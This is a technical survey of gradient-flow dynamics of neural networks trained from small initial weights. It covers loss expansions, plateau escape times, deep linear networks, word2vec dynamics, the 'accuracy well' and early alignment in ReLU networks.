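Biases inside the network affect the expansion less. In a two-layer network, a hidden bias acts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the expansion is unchanged. In deeper networks, the product of an output weight and a bias in the last hidden layer contributes a term of degree two whenever E[y] is not zero. This lowers κ to 2 at any depth. As before, subtracting the average target removes this term.

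An activation that is non-zero at zero initially acts like an output bias. A sigmoid unit outputs ½ at zero, so the first term of a·sigmoid(bx) is ½a. Centring the targets removes their correlation with this term but leaves its squared term in the loss, ⅛a², which has the same degree as the remaining correlation term, −¼abE[yx]. With E[yx] = 1, the correlation term alone would give a growth rate of 0.25, while both terms together give 0.155. The multiplicity defined by Zhou and colleagues depends only on derivatives, so it does not reflect this difference, and they class sigmoid and softplus with tanh.

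Normalization layers rule out the expansion more thoroughly. Batch normalization divides a layer's values by their standard deviation, so its output does not shrink with the weights before it. The output is undefined when those weights are zero, and the gradient grows like 1/α as α goes to zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, but it matters only once the standard deviation is very small. One can still expand the loss in the weights after the last normalization layer. If only the output layer comes after it, the leading term usually has degree one, and there is no plateau at the start. A skip connection from the input straight to the output layer has the same effect, because the network then contains an ordinary linear model.

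### Deep linear networks as a check

Saxe and colleagues provided an exact solution to test such expansions against, back in 2013. For a pair of weights with target strength s, the product u = ab starts at u₀ = α² and follows

u(t) = se^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀).

Expanding this in u₀ gives u₀e^(2st) − (u₀²/s)e^(2st)(e^(2st) − 1) + …. The first term is the solution of the leading-order flow, and the second has the same form as the correction computed above.

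A full two-layer linear network has many such pairs, one for each singular value s of the input-output correlation matrix. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the loss is the sum of (s − a·b)² over all pairs, where a and b are now weight vectors, plus squared products between different pairs. Those products make the pairs compete for hidden units. They have degree four, so they drop out at leading order, and each pair grows independently at a rate proportional to s. This helps explain why the formula also worked well from small random starts.

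The expansion stops being accurate at different times for different pairs. With α = 0.01, a pair with s = 2 reaches half its final strength at t ≈ 2.5, when a pair with s = 1 is still at 1.4% of its final strength. The expansion of the full loss fails when the s = 2 pair leaves the expansion's range, although the leading-order formula for the s = 1 pair is still accurate at that time.

For n layers of equal strength, Saxe and colleagues derive

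du/dt = nu^(2−2/n)(s − u),

and replacing s − u with s gives the leading-order flow. The first correction can then be worked out for other depths. For three weights that start equal, with s = 1, it is a fraction ½w³ of the leading solution w, instead of ½w² for two weights. It reaches 10% when the leading-order flow puts w at 0.58, compared with 0.45 for two weights, so the approximation holds for slightly larger weights in the deeper network. For nonlinear networks such as tanh, Saxe and colleagues expect their solutions to describe only early learning, before the activations leave their linear range.

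During the plateau the leading-order flow can change a network's predictions completely while the loss stays flat. A classifier picks the class with the largest output, so its decisions don't depend on the overall scale of the outputs. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, study what this does to accuracy. For two linear layers W₁ and W₂ with suitably rescaled inputs, the leading-order flow is

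dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀT, dW₂/dt = TW₁ᵀ,

where T is the best linear predictor. In a wide network, the product W₂W₁ at first grows roughly in proportion to T, and the network classifies about as well as T does. Later the component with the largest singular value outgrows the others. If that component cannot tell some classes apart, accuracy falls, and it recovers only when the weaker components grow and the loss drops.

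For one synthetic task, Gusev and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches 100%, falls to zero and then returns to 100%. They saw the same pattern in ReLU networks on MNIST and in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. With three or more layers, the leading-order flow is nonlinear, and their theorem for that case requires the largest singular value to be unique.

### Word vectors trained on Wikipedia

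*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) applies the expansion to word2vec trained on real text. Word2vec is a 2013 algorithm that gives every word a vector and adjusts the vectors so that words occurring near each other have large dot products. If z is the dot product of two word vectors, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)) for a pair found together in the text and log(1 + e^z) for a pair drawn at random.

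Near zero,

log(1 + e^(−z)) = ln 2 − ½z + ⅛z² − z⁴/192 + ….

Karkada and colleagues keep the terms up to z². Since z has degree two in the weights, this is a fourth-order expansion of the loss. The series has no z³ term, so the first dropped term is the z⁴ term, which has degree eight in the weights. At z = 1 its magnitude is 0.005, compared with 0.125 for the last term kept. Unlike the leading term alone, the truncated loss has a minimum, so the vectors stop growing.

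To solve the flow, they make one more change, which is to weight the word pairs so that every pair counts equally. Completing the square then turns the loss into a constant plus a multiple of ‖WWᵀ − M‖². The rows of W are the word vectors, and M has the entries

Mᵢⱼ = (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) / (½(pᵢⱼ + pᵢpⱼ)),

where pᵢ is the frequency of word i and pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur together. An entry is zero if two words meet as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they meet three times as often.

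The solution resembles that of Saxe and colleagues. In suitable units of time, the squared size of the vectors along the k-th eigenvector of M grows along a logistic curve from its initial value s₀² to the eigenvalue λₖ, and this takes a time of about

(1/λₖ) ln(λₖ/s₀²).

The vectors therefore pick up the eigenvectors one at a time, starting with the one with the largest eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues prove this for vectors that start aligned with the eigenvectors. For small random vectors, they give a derivation but not a full proof.

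They tested the theory on 2 billion words from English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 numbers. The predicted growth curves closely matched training on the truncated loss, even though the training used random batches, finite steps and initial weights that were not especially small. The first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. The final vectors performed much like those of word2vec on three standard tests. In one, the model supplies the missing word in analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what". The other two compare the model's ranking of similar words with a human ranking.

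| Method | Analogies solved | Similarity, MEN | Similarity, WordSim353 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Training on the truncated loss | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Factorizing M directly | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Factorizing the exact minimizer of the word2vec loss | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The last row shows the advantage of approximating the loss instead of its minimum. Without a limit on the length of the vectors, the dot products that minimize the word2vec loss are the logarithms of pᵢⱼ/(pᵢpⱼ). These diverge for pairs of words that almost never occur together, and a least-squares fit with 200 numbers per word wastes most of its capacity on such pairs. The entries of M, by contrast, always lie between −2 and 2.

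These scores reflect both the truncation of the loss and the reweighting of word pairs, so they do not test the expansion alone. Karkada and colleagues separated the two in a further experiment on a smaller collection of text. Truncating the loss hardly changed how the main components grew, while the reweighting caused the clean one-at-a-time learning. The truncation made a difference only late in training, when the vectors under the original loss began to diverge. This is good evidence that the expansion holds well beyond the plateau, at least for a model with two linear layers. The theory covers only the version of word2vec with one vector per word, whereas the original algorithm trains two.

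They also expand the loss of SimCLR, a method that trains an image network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. The result is again a matrix factorization, which could explain why SimCLR learned in steps in earlier experiments. They have to assume that the image network stays close to its linearization, an assumption they don't need for word2vec.

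## Solving for the direction of growth and the escape time

The leading-order flow keeps only the leading term of the loss, but it is still a set of coupled nonlinear equations, one for each weight. Because the leading term is homogeneous, we can solve first for the direction of the weights and then for how fast they grow along it. This gives the escape time, which is roughly the length of the plateau before the loss first drops.

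### Separating the direction from the norm

Let the weights be θ = ρv, where ρ is their norm and v is a unit vector, and let ℓ be the leading term, which has degree κ. Its gradient has degree κ − 1, so ∇ℓ(ρv) = ρ^(κ−1)∇ℓ(v). Differentiating ℓ(cv) = c^κ ℓ(v) with respect to c at c = 1 gives Euler's theorem, v·∇ℓ(v) = κℓ(v).

The flow moves the weights at velocity −ρ^(κ−1)∇ℓ(v). The part of this velocity along v changes the norm:

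dρ/dt = −κρ^(κ−1)ℓ(v).

The rest is perpendicular to v and turns it. Moving the tip of a vector of length ρ sideways by a small distance d turns the vector through an angle d/ρ, which removes one power of ρ:

dv/dt = −ρ^(κ−2)(I − vvᵀ)∇ℓ(v).

The matrix I − vvᵀ removes the component along v. Bantzis and colleagues derive both equations and note that the direction changes much faster than the norm when ρ is small. The absolute rates differ by a factor of about 1/ρ, or 100 at ρ = 0.01, but the relative growth rate of the norm, (1/ρ)dρ/dt, is of the same order as the rate of turning. So the norm grows by some constant factor while the direction settles, and stays of order α.

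The factor ρ^(κ−2) appears in both the rate of turning and the relative growth rate, and a change of clock removes it. Let τ be a time variable with dτ = ρ^(κ−2)dt. Then

dv/dτ = −(I − vvᵀ)∇ℓ(v), d(ln ρ)/dτ = −κℓ(v).

The equation for v no longer contains ρ, so we can solve it alone. It describes gradient flow on ℓ, confined to the unit sphere. Integrating the equation for ρ then gives the norm, and dt = ρ^(2−κ)dτ converts back to ordinary time. The initialization scale α sets only the starting value of ρ, so the direction v follows the same path for every α.

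For the two-weight loss, ℓ = −ab and κ = 2, so τ = t. If the weights start at a = 0.02 and b = 0, they point along the a axis, 45 degrees away from the line a = b. The solution is a = 0.02 cosh t and b = 0.02 sinh t. The angle from the a axis is 37 degrees at t = 1 and 44 degrees at t = 2, when the loss has fallen by only about 1%.

In *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Kumar and Haupt (2024) prove a general version of this for networks whose output is homogeneous of degree two. If α is small enough, the direction comes within a chosen tolerance of its limit in a time that does not depend on α, and the norm grows by at most a constant factor. The theorem also allows for starts from which the weights shrink towards zero, like b = −a. They illustrate it with 20 squared-ReLU hidden units, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁵. Over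 50,000 steps of gradient descent, the loss and the norm barely changed, but every unit turned to one of a few final directions.

### Escape directions

The flow on the sphere stops where ∇ℓ(v) is parallel to v. If ℓ(v) is negative there, v is an escape direction, and the weights grow along it in a straight line at the rate

dρ/dt = γρ^(κ−1), with γ = −κℓ(v).

When κ = 2, the leading term is a quadratic form. The escape directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian at zero with negative eigenvalues, and γ is minus the eigenvalue. From almost every starting point, the flow aligns with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is most negative. For −ab, this direction is (1, 1)/√2 or its opposite, with γ = 1.

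For larger κ, several escape directions can attract nearby starts, and the starting direction determines which one the weights approach. The term −abc has four, all with γ = 1/√3: (1, 1, 1)/√3 and the three vectors formed by flipping two of its signs. Some starts never escape. For example, from a = b = α and c = −α, the product abc is negative and all three weights shrink towards zero. But if the three sizes all differ, the smallest weight eventually changes sign, and the product becomes positive and keeps growing.

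Using only the leading term needs justification, because the effect of the small terms it drops can accumulate over a long escape. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) justify it for deep linear networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. They prove that, among paths that tend to zero as t → −∞, each sufficiently fast escape path of the true loss corresponds to exactly one path of the leading-order flow. With two layers, this covers paths that grow at more than a third of the maximum rate, and corresponding paths that grow like e^(γt) differ by terms of order e^(3γt). In the two-weight example, the true escape path e^t/√(1 + e^(2t)) differs from the leading-order path e^t by about ½e^(3t) when t is large and negative.

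### How long the escape takes

Integrating dρ/dt = γρ^(κ−1) from a starting norm ρ₀ to a threshold ρ₁ gives the escape time.

| Order κ | Norm at time t | Time to reach ρ₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ρ₀ + γt | (ρ₁ − ρ₀)/γ |
| 2 | ρ₀e^(γt) | ln(ρ₁/ρ₀)/γ |
| Above 2 | (ρ₀^(−(κ−2)) − (κ−2)γt)^(−1/(κ−2)) | (ρ₀^(−(κ−2)) − ρ₁^(−(κ−2)))/((κ−2)γ) |

Since ρ₀ is proportional to α, the escape time is of order ln(1/α) for κ = 2 and α^(−(κ−2)) for κ above 2. For κ above 2, the norm in the reduced equation becomes infinite at the finite time ρ₀^(−(κ−2))/((κ−2)γ). The full flow does not blow up like this, because the terms omitted from the expansion slow the growth once the weights are of order one.

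The escape time depends strongly on depth, as a chain of n equal weights with target 1 shows. Each weight starts at α, and the loss is ½(1 − wⁿ)². The leading-order flow is dw/dt = w^(n−1), and the table gives the time this flow takes to reach w = 1. The last column comes from the full flow.

| Depth n | Escape time, α = 0.01 | Escape time, α = 0.001 | Time for the loss to fall from 90% to 10% of its initial value, α = 0.01 |
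| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 99 | 999 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 2.1 |

The drop takes about two units of time at every depth, but the plateau before it is about a thousand times longer for the deepest chain than for the shallowest. At a step size of 0.01, the four-layer chain's plateau would last about 500,000 steps and its drop about 200. The reduced equation predicts the timing well, even though it is inaccurate during the drop. In the full flow, the product reaches one half at t = 4.6, 99.1 and 4,999.7 for the three depths.

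In deep chains the escape time depends much more on the size of the initial weights than on the exact threshold. With four layers, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 shortens the escape time by only 1.5 units out of 5,000, while making the initial weights 20% larger shortens it to about 3,500. With two layers, the same increase in the weights only shortens it from 4.6 to 4.4. We should therefore expect plateau lengths to vary widely between runs with different random initial weights when κ is above 2.

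The exponent does not depend on starting along an escape direction. For the rescaled weights θ/α, the leading-order flow contains α only in the factor α^(κ−2), so measuring time in units of α^(−(κ−2)) removes α. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (Kumar and Haupt, 2024) uses this rescaling to extend its theorem to homogeneous networks of degree above two. For these networks, the direction settles in a time proportional to α^(−(κ−2)), while the norm is still of order α. The proof assumes a smoother gradient than deep ReLU networks have, so it does not cover them.

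When κ is above 2, turning and growing thus take times of the same order in α, so turning can occupy much of the plateau. For example, under gradient flow on the term −abc, starting from a = 0 and b = c = 0.01, the solution is a = 0.01 tan(0.01t) and b = c = 0.01/cos(0.01t). All three variables blow up at about t = 157.

| Flow time t | Angle from (1, 1, 1) | Norm of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
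| 0 | 35° | 0.014 |
| 79 | 9° | 0.022 |
| 140 | 0.4° | 0.10 |

The direction is still 9 degrees off halfway through the wait. At t = 140 it has settled, and the loss has fallen by only 0.04%. A start with the same norm along (1, 1, 1) would blow up at t = 122, so the poor initial direction delays the blow-up by about 35 units of time.

Jacot and colleagues found the same scaling for deep linear networks in 2021, with κ equal to the depth. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, derive it again for random initial weights. They also find that when much of the target lies along low-variance input directions, the loss of a deeper network falls with a steeper power law after the escape. This comparison leaves out the deeper network's longer plateau because they measure time from the escape.

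### Competition between modes

Each example so far has had one target. A linear network with several outputs has a mode for each singular value of the input–output correlation matrix, and the modes grow at different rates. Suppose two pairs of weights have target strengths 2 and 1, and all four weights start at α. At leading order, the weights grow as αe^(2t) in the stronger pair and αe^t in the weaker pair. When the stronger weights reach 1, e^t equals α^(−1/2), so the weaker weights are at α^(1/2). For α = 0.01, the weaker weights are at 0.1 and their product is 0.01, compared with a target of 1.

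For general strengths s₁ > s₂, the weaker pair is at α^(1−s₂/s₁) when the stronger pair reaches 1. If the strengths are close, the separation nearly disappears. With strengths of 2 and 1.9 and α = 0.01, the weaker pair is at 0.79, and α would have to be 10⁻²⁰ to keep it at 0.1. Depth increases the separation, because in a deeper chain the relative growth rate rises with the size of the weights. The next table gives the weaker chain's weights when the stronger one reaches 1, again for α = 0.01.

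| Depth | Strengths 2 and 1 | Strengths 2 and 1.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.045 |

The stronger chain doesn't always escape first. At depth 3, a chain of strength 1 that starts at 0.03 escapes at t = 32, while a chain of strength 2 that starts at 0.01 escapes at t = 49.5. Shrinking both starts by the same factor does not change the order. At depth 2, the stronger pair would escape first from these starts (t = 2.3 against t = 3.5), and for any fixed ratio of starting sizes it escapes first once α is small enough.

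In a fully connected linear network, unlike in separate chains, the weights can rotate from a weaker mode toward the strongest, so the weaker escape directions are unstable. For such networks, Jacot and colleagues prove that the first escape follows the largest singular value, if it is unique, and that every weight matrix then has rank one. With Gaussian initial weights, this happens with probability 1 for up to three layers. For deeper networks, they prove only that the probability is at least one half, because they cannot rule out that the flow gets stuck at zero or at a connected saddle, but they conjecture that it is 1. The fastest escape directions of deep ReLU networks also have nearly rank-one matrices in their later layers.

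### The number of small layers

These results rely on homogeneity or linearity, which activations such as tanh, GELU and SiLU lack. Rawal and DeWeese recover the escape law for these activations by measuring how far the layers drift out of balance.

Multiply the weights Wⱼ of layer j by 1 + ε, and let Rⱼ be the rate at which the loss changes with ε. Gradient flow then changes the squared norm of Wⱼ at the rate −2Rⱼ. Now compare layer j with the next one. Scaling layer j scales the inputs z of the activation σ between them, and scaling layer j + 1 has the same effect as scaling the activation's outputs. To first order, the two changes alter σ(z) by εzσ′(z) and εσ(z). Subtracting gives

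d(‖Wⱼ₊₁‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖²)/dt = 2E[ξ·(zσ′(z) − σ(z))],

where ξ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation's outputs. This identity is exact for any differentiable loss. The last bracket is small near zero, so the layers stay nearly balanced while the signals are small. Rawal and DeWeese also prove a matrix version, because the norm of a layer does not show in which direction it is growing.

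Near-balance reduces the network to a feedback loop between two numbers, the strength of the signal through the first layer and the overlap between the network's output and the target. The overlap makes the first layer grow, and near-balance makes the other small layers grow with it, which increases the overlap.

A linear chain shows what the loop predicts. Let r of its weights start at α, and let the others have a product p of order one. If Γ is the correlation between input and target, the small weights follow

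dw/dt ≈ pΓw^(r−1).

This is the norm equation from before, with r in place of κ. The large weights hardly move, because c² − w² is conserved for a large weight c and a small weight w. A weight that starts at 1 is still only about 1.02 when the small ones reach 0.2. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same scaling holds for deep nonlinear networks when the first r layers are small:

| Small layers r | Escape time |
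| --- | --- |
| 1 | of order 1/Γ |
| 2 | of order ln(1/α)/Γ |
| 3 or more | of order α^(−(r−2))/Γ |

Total depth affects only the constant factor in the escape time. For a ten-layer chain with α = 0.01 and p = Γ = 1, the escape time is about 5 when two layers are small and about 10¹⁵ when all ten are.

To test the law, they trained finite-width networks with r from 1 to 6 by gradient flow. For each r, they fitted one constant at the smallest initialization scale α, then predicted the escape times at the other scales. The predictions closely matched the median escape times over 12 random starts. Because the constant is fitted, this tests only how the escape time depends on α, not its absolute value. The main experiments used tanh, but GELU and SiLU gave almost identical results at r = 4. For all three, the fitted constant shifted by about 1% when α rose from 12% to 27% of the threshold, and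 by about 10% when α reached 60%.

For a nonlinear network, Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], so features in the target can reinforce or cancel one another. With two equally strong features and inputs that have equal variance in every direction, increasing the angle between the features from 90 to 150 degrees reduces Γ by a factor of 2.7, which should make the plateau 2.7 times longer. In experiments that varied the features' angles and the input covariance, escape times predicted from Γ were off by 0.8% on average. Predictions from the sum of the feature strengths, which ignores the features' directions, were off by 49%.

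Γ is also easy to compute for a real dataset by averaging yx over the examples. With MNIST and CIFAR-10 images as inputs and several artificial targets, a constant fitted on one MNIST run predicted the escape times of the other runs on both datasets. This also worked for targets made from the class labels, with a separately fitted constant. The predictions held for both full-batch and stochastic gradient descent.

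The theorem assumes squared loss, a single output, a non-zero Γ, and an activation that is zero at zero and has a positive slope there. The initial output must also have a positive overlap with the target, and this overlap must not be unusually small. With several outputs, E[yx] is a matrix instead of a vector, and its modes can compete.

### Accuracy can change while the loss is flat

Gusev and colleagues use the term "accuracy well" for the pattern described earlier, in which accuracy rises, collapses and recovers. The rise and most of the collapse happen on the plateau.

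For two linear layers, competition between modes explains both. If the initial weights are random with standard deviation α and the hidden layer has H units, the leading-order flow makes the average strength of a mode with singular value s grow as

Hα² sinh(2st).

For small t, sinh(2st) is close to 2st, so every mode grows in proportion to its singular value, and the average network ranks the classes in the same order as the best linear predictor. In a wide network, this signal soon exceeds the random part of the output, which is smaller by a factor of about √H. Later, sinh(2st) is close to ½e^(2st), and the mode with the largest singular value dominates. For singular values of 2 and 1, the ratio of the larger mode to the smaller is 2.0 at t = 0.1, 7.5 at t = 1 and 55 at t = 2.

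Once a single mode dominates, the network multiplies one fixed list of class scores by a number that depends on the input. The ranking of the classes then depends only on the sign of that number, so the network predicts at most two classes. With ten equally common classes, its accuracy cannot exceed 20%.

In the synthetic task where accuracy provably goes from 100% to zero and back, the network learns a random map, which assigns each of p inputs to one of p outputs at random. An output that receives n inputs has singular value √n, so outputs with more inputs grow faster. On average, each input's highest score stays on the correct output. But random errors in the scores of the faster-growing outputs are amplified too, and for most inputs they eventually exceed the correct score. The final recovery to 100% requires H to be more than about 63% of p, the fraction of outputs that a random map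 uses. Narrower networks can classify better early in training than much later.

Replacing the random map with a permutation removes the competition. Every output then receives exactly one input, so all the singular values equal 1. Gusev and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small α, the accuracy of a wide two-layer network then rises to 100% without ever falling. In their experiments, however, a three-layer network trained on a permutation developed a well. Their theory for deeper networks does not cover this case, because no singular value is larger than the rest. The well may form because, as in the chains above, the ratio between the sizes of equally strong modes grows during training with three layers, whereas it stays constant with two. At depth 3, when a chain that started at 0.012 reaches 1, an equally strong chain that started at 0.010 has reached only 0.057.

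The experiments on real images used nonlinear networks, to which the proofs do not apply. When a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases was trained on MNIST, the well appeared in all five random starts. It appeared with plain stochastic gradient descent, with momentum and, in a shallower form, with Adam. In a related run, Gusev and colleagues tracked how many hidden units contributed to the differences between class scores, and how evenly the network used the ten labels. Both measures fell sharply at the bottom of the well, where the network assigned nearly every image to very few classes. This resembles the mechanism in two-layer linear networks but does not prove that the cause is the same.

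A network with two convolutional layers was trained on CIFAR-10, starting from weights with standard deviation 0.0001. Its accuracy rose well above chance, then fell almost back to chance, while the cross-entropy loss stayed near ln 10, its value when all outputs are zero. Accuracy recovered when the loss began to drop. Accuracy on test images followed the same course, so the network had learned something general about the classes during the plateau and then lost it. We therefore can't tell from a flat loss curve whether a network is learning.

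Several controls had no pronounced well:

- **Large initial weights.** With a standard deviation of 0.004, the same CIFAR-10 network improved from the start.
- **A single linear layer.** On MNIST, a linear classifier trained directly showed no well even at an initialization scale of 10⁻⁹. Linear networks with two or three layers did, although they can represent exactly the same functions. For inputs with equal variance in every direction, the flow of a single layer moves in a straight line to the best linear predictor, so its accuracy can never fall by more than that predictor's own error rate.
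- **An output bias.** Adding one to the ReLU network on MNIST suppressed the well, while a bias in the hidden layer did not. A likely reason is that an output bias quickly learns the average label. Without it, the dominant mode may have to fit that average, which does nothing to tell the digits apart.

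## Handling ReLU networks, whose loss has no Taylor series at zero

Adding a ReLU to the two-weight example changes the loss to ½(1 − a·max(0, b))², which equals ½ − ab + ½a²b² when b is positive and ½ when b is negative. No single polynomial matches both halves, so the loss has no Taylor series at zero. Shrinking the weights does not avoid the problem, because the kink lies along the line b = 0, which passes through the origin.

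The kink also changes which runs escape from zero. In the linear example, a run fails to escape only if it starts with b = −a. With the ReLU, a run that starts with negative b never moves, because the gradient there is zero. A run that starts with positive b also fails if a is negative and larger in magnitude than b, because b then shrinks to zero and the unit becomes permanently inactive. Three eighths of all starting directions lead away from zero.

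### The correlation function

Expanding the loss in the network's output still works, because the output is small near zero weights. In a ReLU network with k layers and no biases, the correlation between output and target has degree k, and the squared output has degree 2k. If the squared loss is summed over the examples instead of averaged, which only changes the unit of time, the weights at leading order move uphill on

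N(θ) = Σyᵢf(xᵢ; θ),

which Kumar and Haupt call the neural correlation function. For the logistic loss with labels ±1, yᵢ/2 replaces yᵢ.

The earlier equations for direction and norm assume only homogeneity, so they still hold with −N as the leading term. The possible final directions are the critical points of N on the unit sphere, which Kumar and Haupt call KKT points, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for constrained optimization. The ones where N is positive are the escape directions.

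For a two-layer network, f(x) is a sum of terms a·max(0, w·x), one for each hidden unit, or neuron. At leading order, each neuron moves independently:

dw/dt = aD(w), da/dt = w·D(w),

where D(w) is the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples that activate the neuron, meaning those with w·xᵢ > 0. The flow conserves a² − ‖w‖². If a neuron starts with |a| = ‖w‖, its output weight a therefore keeps its sign, and w turns toward D if a is positive and toward −D if a is negative. D itself changes only when an example switches on or off.

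### Two examples and two neurons

In *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion use a dataset small enough to work through by hand. The input (−0.5, 1) has target −1, and the input (2, 1) has target 1. Both inputs have second coordinate 1, so its weight acts as a bias. The two inputs are perpendicular.

Start a neuron with output weight α and with hidden weights of length α that point halfway between the two inputs. Both examples activate it, so

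D = (2, 1) − (−0.5, 1) = (2.5, 0).

This turns the neuron away from the first input. Once it has turned 45 degrees, it is perpendicular to that input, which no longer activates it. D is then (2, 1), the direction the neuron already points, so it stops turning and only grows. A second neuron with the same hidden weights but output weight −α turns toward the first input instead. The table gives the results for α = 10⁻⁶.

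| | Positive output weight | Negative output weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final direction | (2, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Time spent turning | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Norm of w after turning | 2.1α | 1.06α |
| Growth rate afterwards | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Time to reach half the target | 6.1 | 12.6 |

As in other models with κ = 2, only the growth times depend on α. The loss drops from 1 to 0.5 around t = 6.1, stays there for several units of time, and then drops to zero. Boursier and colleagues trained 60 neurons from a similar initialization scale. The network left its first plateau near step 5,000 and its second near step 11,000, and the ratio of these times is roughly the predicted value of two.

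The trained function has two kinks. A straight line would also fit both examples, but the squared weights needed to represent it add up to at least 4, compared with 2.7 for the two neurons above.

### From a heuristic to theorems

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, gave the first general account of this early alignment. They define G(w) = w·D(w) and show that neurons with positive output weights climb G on the unit sphere, while those with negative output weights descend it. The neurons gather at the local maxima and minima of G, which they call extremal vectors. These vectors depend on the data, not on the network's width, so in the limit of small α a network of any size can learn only finitely many functions. For example, a network with 200 hidden neurons, trained on five points in a zigzag, usually learned the straight-line interpolation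 between them. The same network learned a much more complicated curve when its initial weights were larger.

Their argument was partly heuristic and assumed infinitesimal weights. Kumar and Haupt's theorem makes it rigorous for networks of degree two, with no restriction on the data. These include two-layer ReLU networks and deeper ReLU networks in which only two layers are trained. The proof compares θ(t)/α with the gradient flow of N from the same direction. It first fixes a time long enough for the direction of the second flow to settle, then takes α small enough that the two stay close until that time.

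The main assumption is that the flow of N has only one solution from the chosen start. This can fail in ReLU networks, because the gradient jumps at a kink and a path that reaches a kink may have several valid ways to continue. In practice, software removes the ambiguity by setting the ReLU's slope at zero to 0.

For networks with a degree of homogeneity above two, Kumar and Haupt's smoothness condition excludes the ReLU but allows its square and higher powers. They trained 20 squared-ReLU neurons together with their output weights. By the time the direction of the weights had settled, one neuron accounted for nearly all of the weights' total size, although the loss had barely changed.

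Neither theorem gives an explicit threshold for how small α must be. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, by Boursier and Flammarion (2024), gives one for two-layer networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations. With initial weights of scale α/√m, where m is the width, the threshold depends on the data but not on m, so the result also covers infinitely wide networks. By a time proportional to ln(1/α), nearly every neuron either points along an extremal vector or is inactive on all examples. Boursier and Flammarion assume that |a| is at least ‖w‖ at the start and that G has no saddle points on the sphere. The saddle-point condition always holds for two-dimensional inputs. They also exclude the few neurons that start almost exactly opposite to their direction of motion, since these can take arbitrarily long to turn.

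### Orthogonal inputs

If all the inputs are perpendicular to one another, the whole run can be solved. Boursier and colleagues (2022) assume that at least one neuron with a positive output weight starts active on all the examples with positive targets, and that at least one with a negative output weight starts active on all those with negative targets. If the inputs also have length 1, the network fits all the positive targets at about the same time, close to ln(1/α) divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The same formula, applied to the negative targets, gives the time at which the network fits them. Between the two resulting drops in the loss, the flow stays near a saddle for a while. As α goes to zero, the norm of the final weights approaches the smallest norm that fits the data.

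The assumption requires an enormous network. A random neuron is active on any one input with probability ½, so if 500 inputs have positive targets, only one neuron in 2⁵⁰¹ has the right sign and is active on all of those inputs.

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*. They write each neuron's norm as α^e and measure time in units of ln(1/α). The exponent e starts at 1 and falls at a rate equal to the square root of the sum of yᵢ² over the examples that the neuron can still fit. These are the unfitted examples that activated it at the start and whose targets have the same sign as its output weight. When a neuron's exponent reaches zero, the neuron jumps to its final size and fits all its remaining examples at once. The other neurons keep their current exponents, but those examples drop out of their sums.

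Take four examples, each with target 1, and three neurons with positive output weights. Neuron A is active on examples 1, 2 and 3, neuron B on 3 and 4, and neuron C only on 4.

| Time | Event | Exponent of A | Exponent of B | Exponent of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.58 | A fits examples 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 0.76 | B fits example 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

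After the first jump, B and C can each fit only example 4, and they grow at the same rate. B reaches a visible size first because example 3 helped it grow earlier, and C never does. The final squared norm is 5.5, compared with a minimum of 4.

Town and colleagues prove that, as α goes to zero, the gradient flow converges to this jump process, uniformly on any closed time interval that contains no jump. This was the first such proof for a network with a nonlinear activation. In an experiment with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the predicted times.

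To fit the data, the network needs at least one neuron for every example that is active on that example and has the right sign. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability ¼, so the chance that some example has no such neuron is at most n(3/4)ᵐ. The width m must therefore exceed about ln(n)/ln(4/3). With 1,000 examples, 41 neurons bring the chance of failure below 1%. The theorem also requires m to be far below 2^(n/2), so that no two neurons start with the same pattern of active examples. Town and colleagues expect that grouping neurons that share a pattern would remove this limit.

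These narrower networks do not reach the minimum norm. Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining targets of its sign, so about ln(n) neurons fit nearly all the targets. For targets of similar size, Town and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared norm is within a constant factor of the minimum.

### Deeper networks and low rank

In a deep linear network, the fastest escape direction has rank one in every layer. Bantzis and colleagues study how far this holds in deep ReLU networks. They scale the weights so that the layers' squared sizes average 1, and define the speed of an escape direction as the value of N there. R is ‖X‖‖y‖ divided by the speed of the fastest escape direction, where ‖X‖ and ‖y‖ are the overall sizes of the inputs and targets.

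Most layers must be close to rank one. The signals leaving a layer, for all examples, form a matrix, and r denotes the share of its squared size that lies outside its largest singular value. Passing these signals through a layer of size 1 leaves at most a fraction √(1 − r) of their size. The product of these fractions over all layers cannot be less than 1/R, so the values of r add up to at most 2 ln R, however deep the network is.

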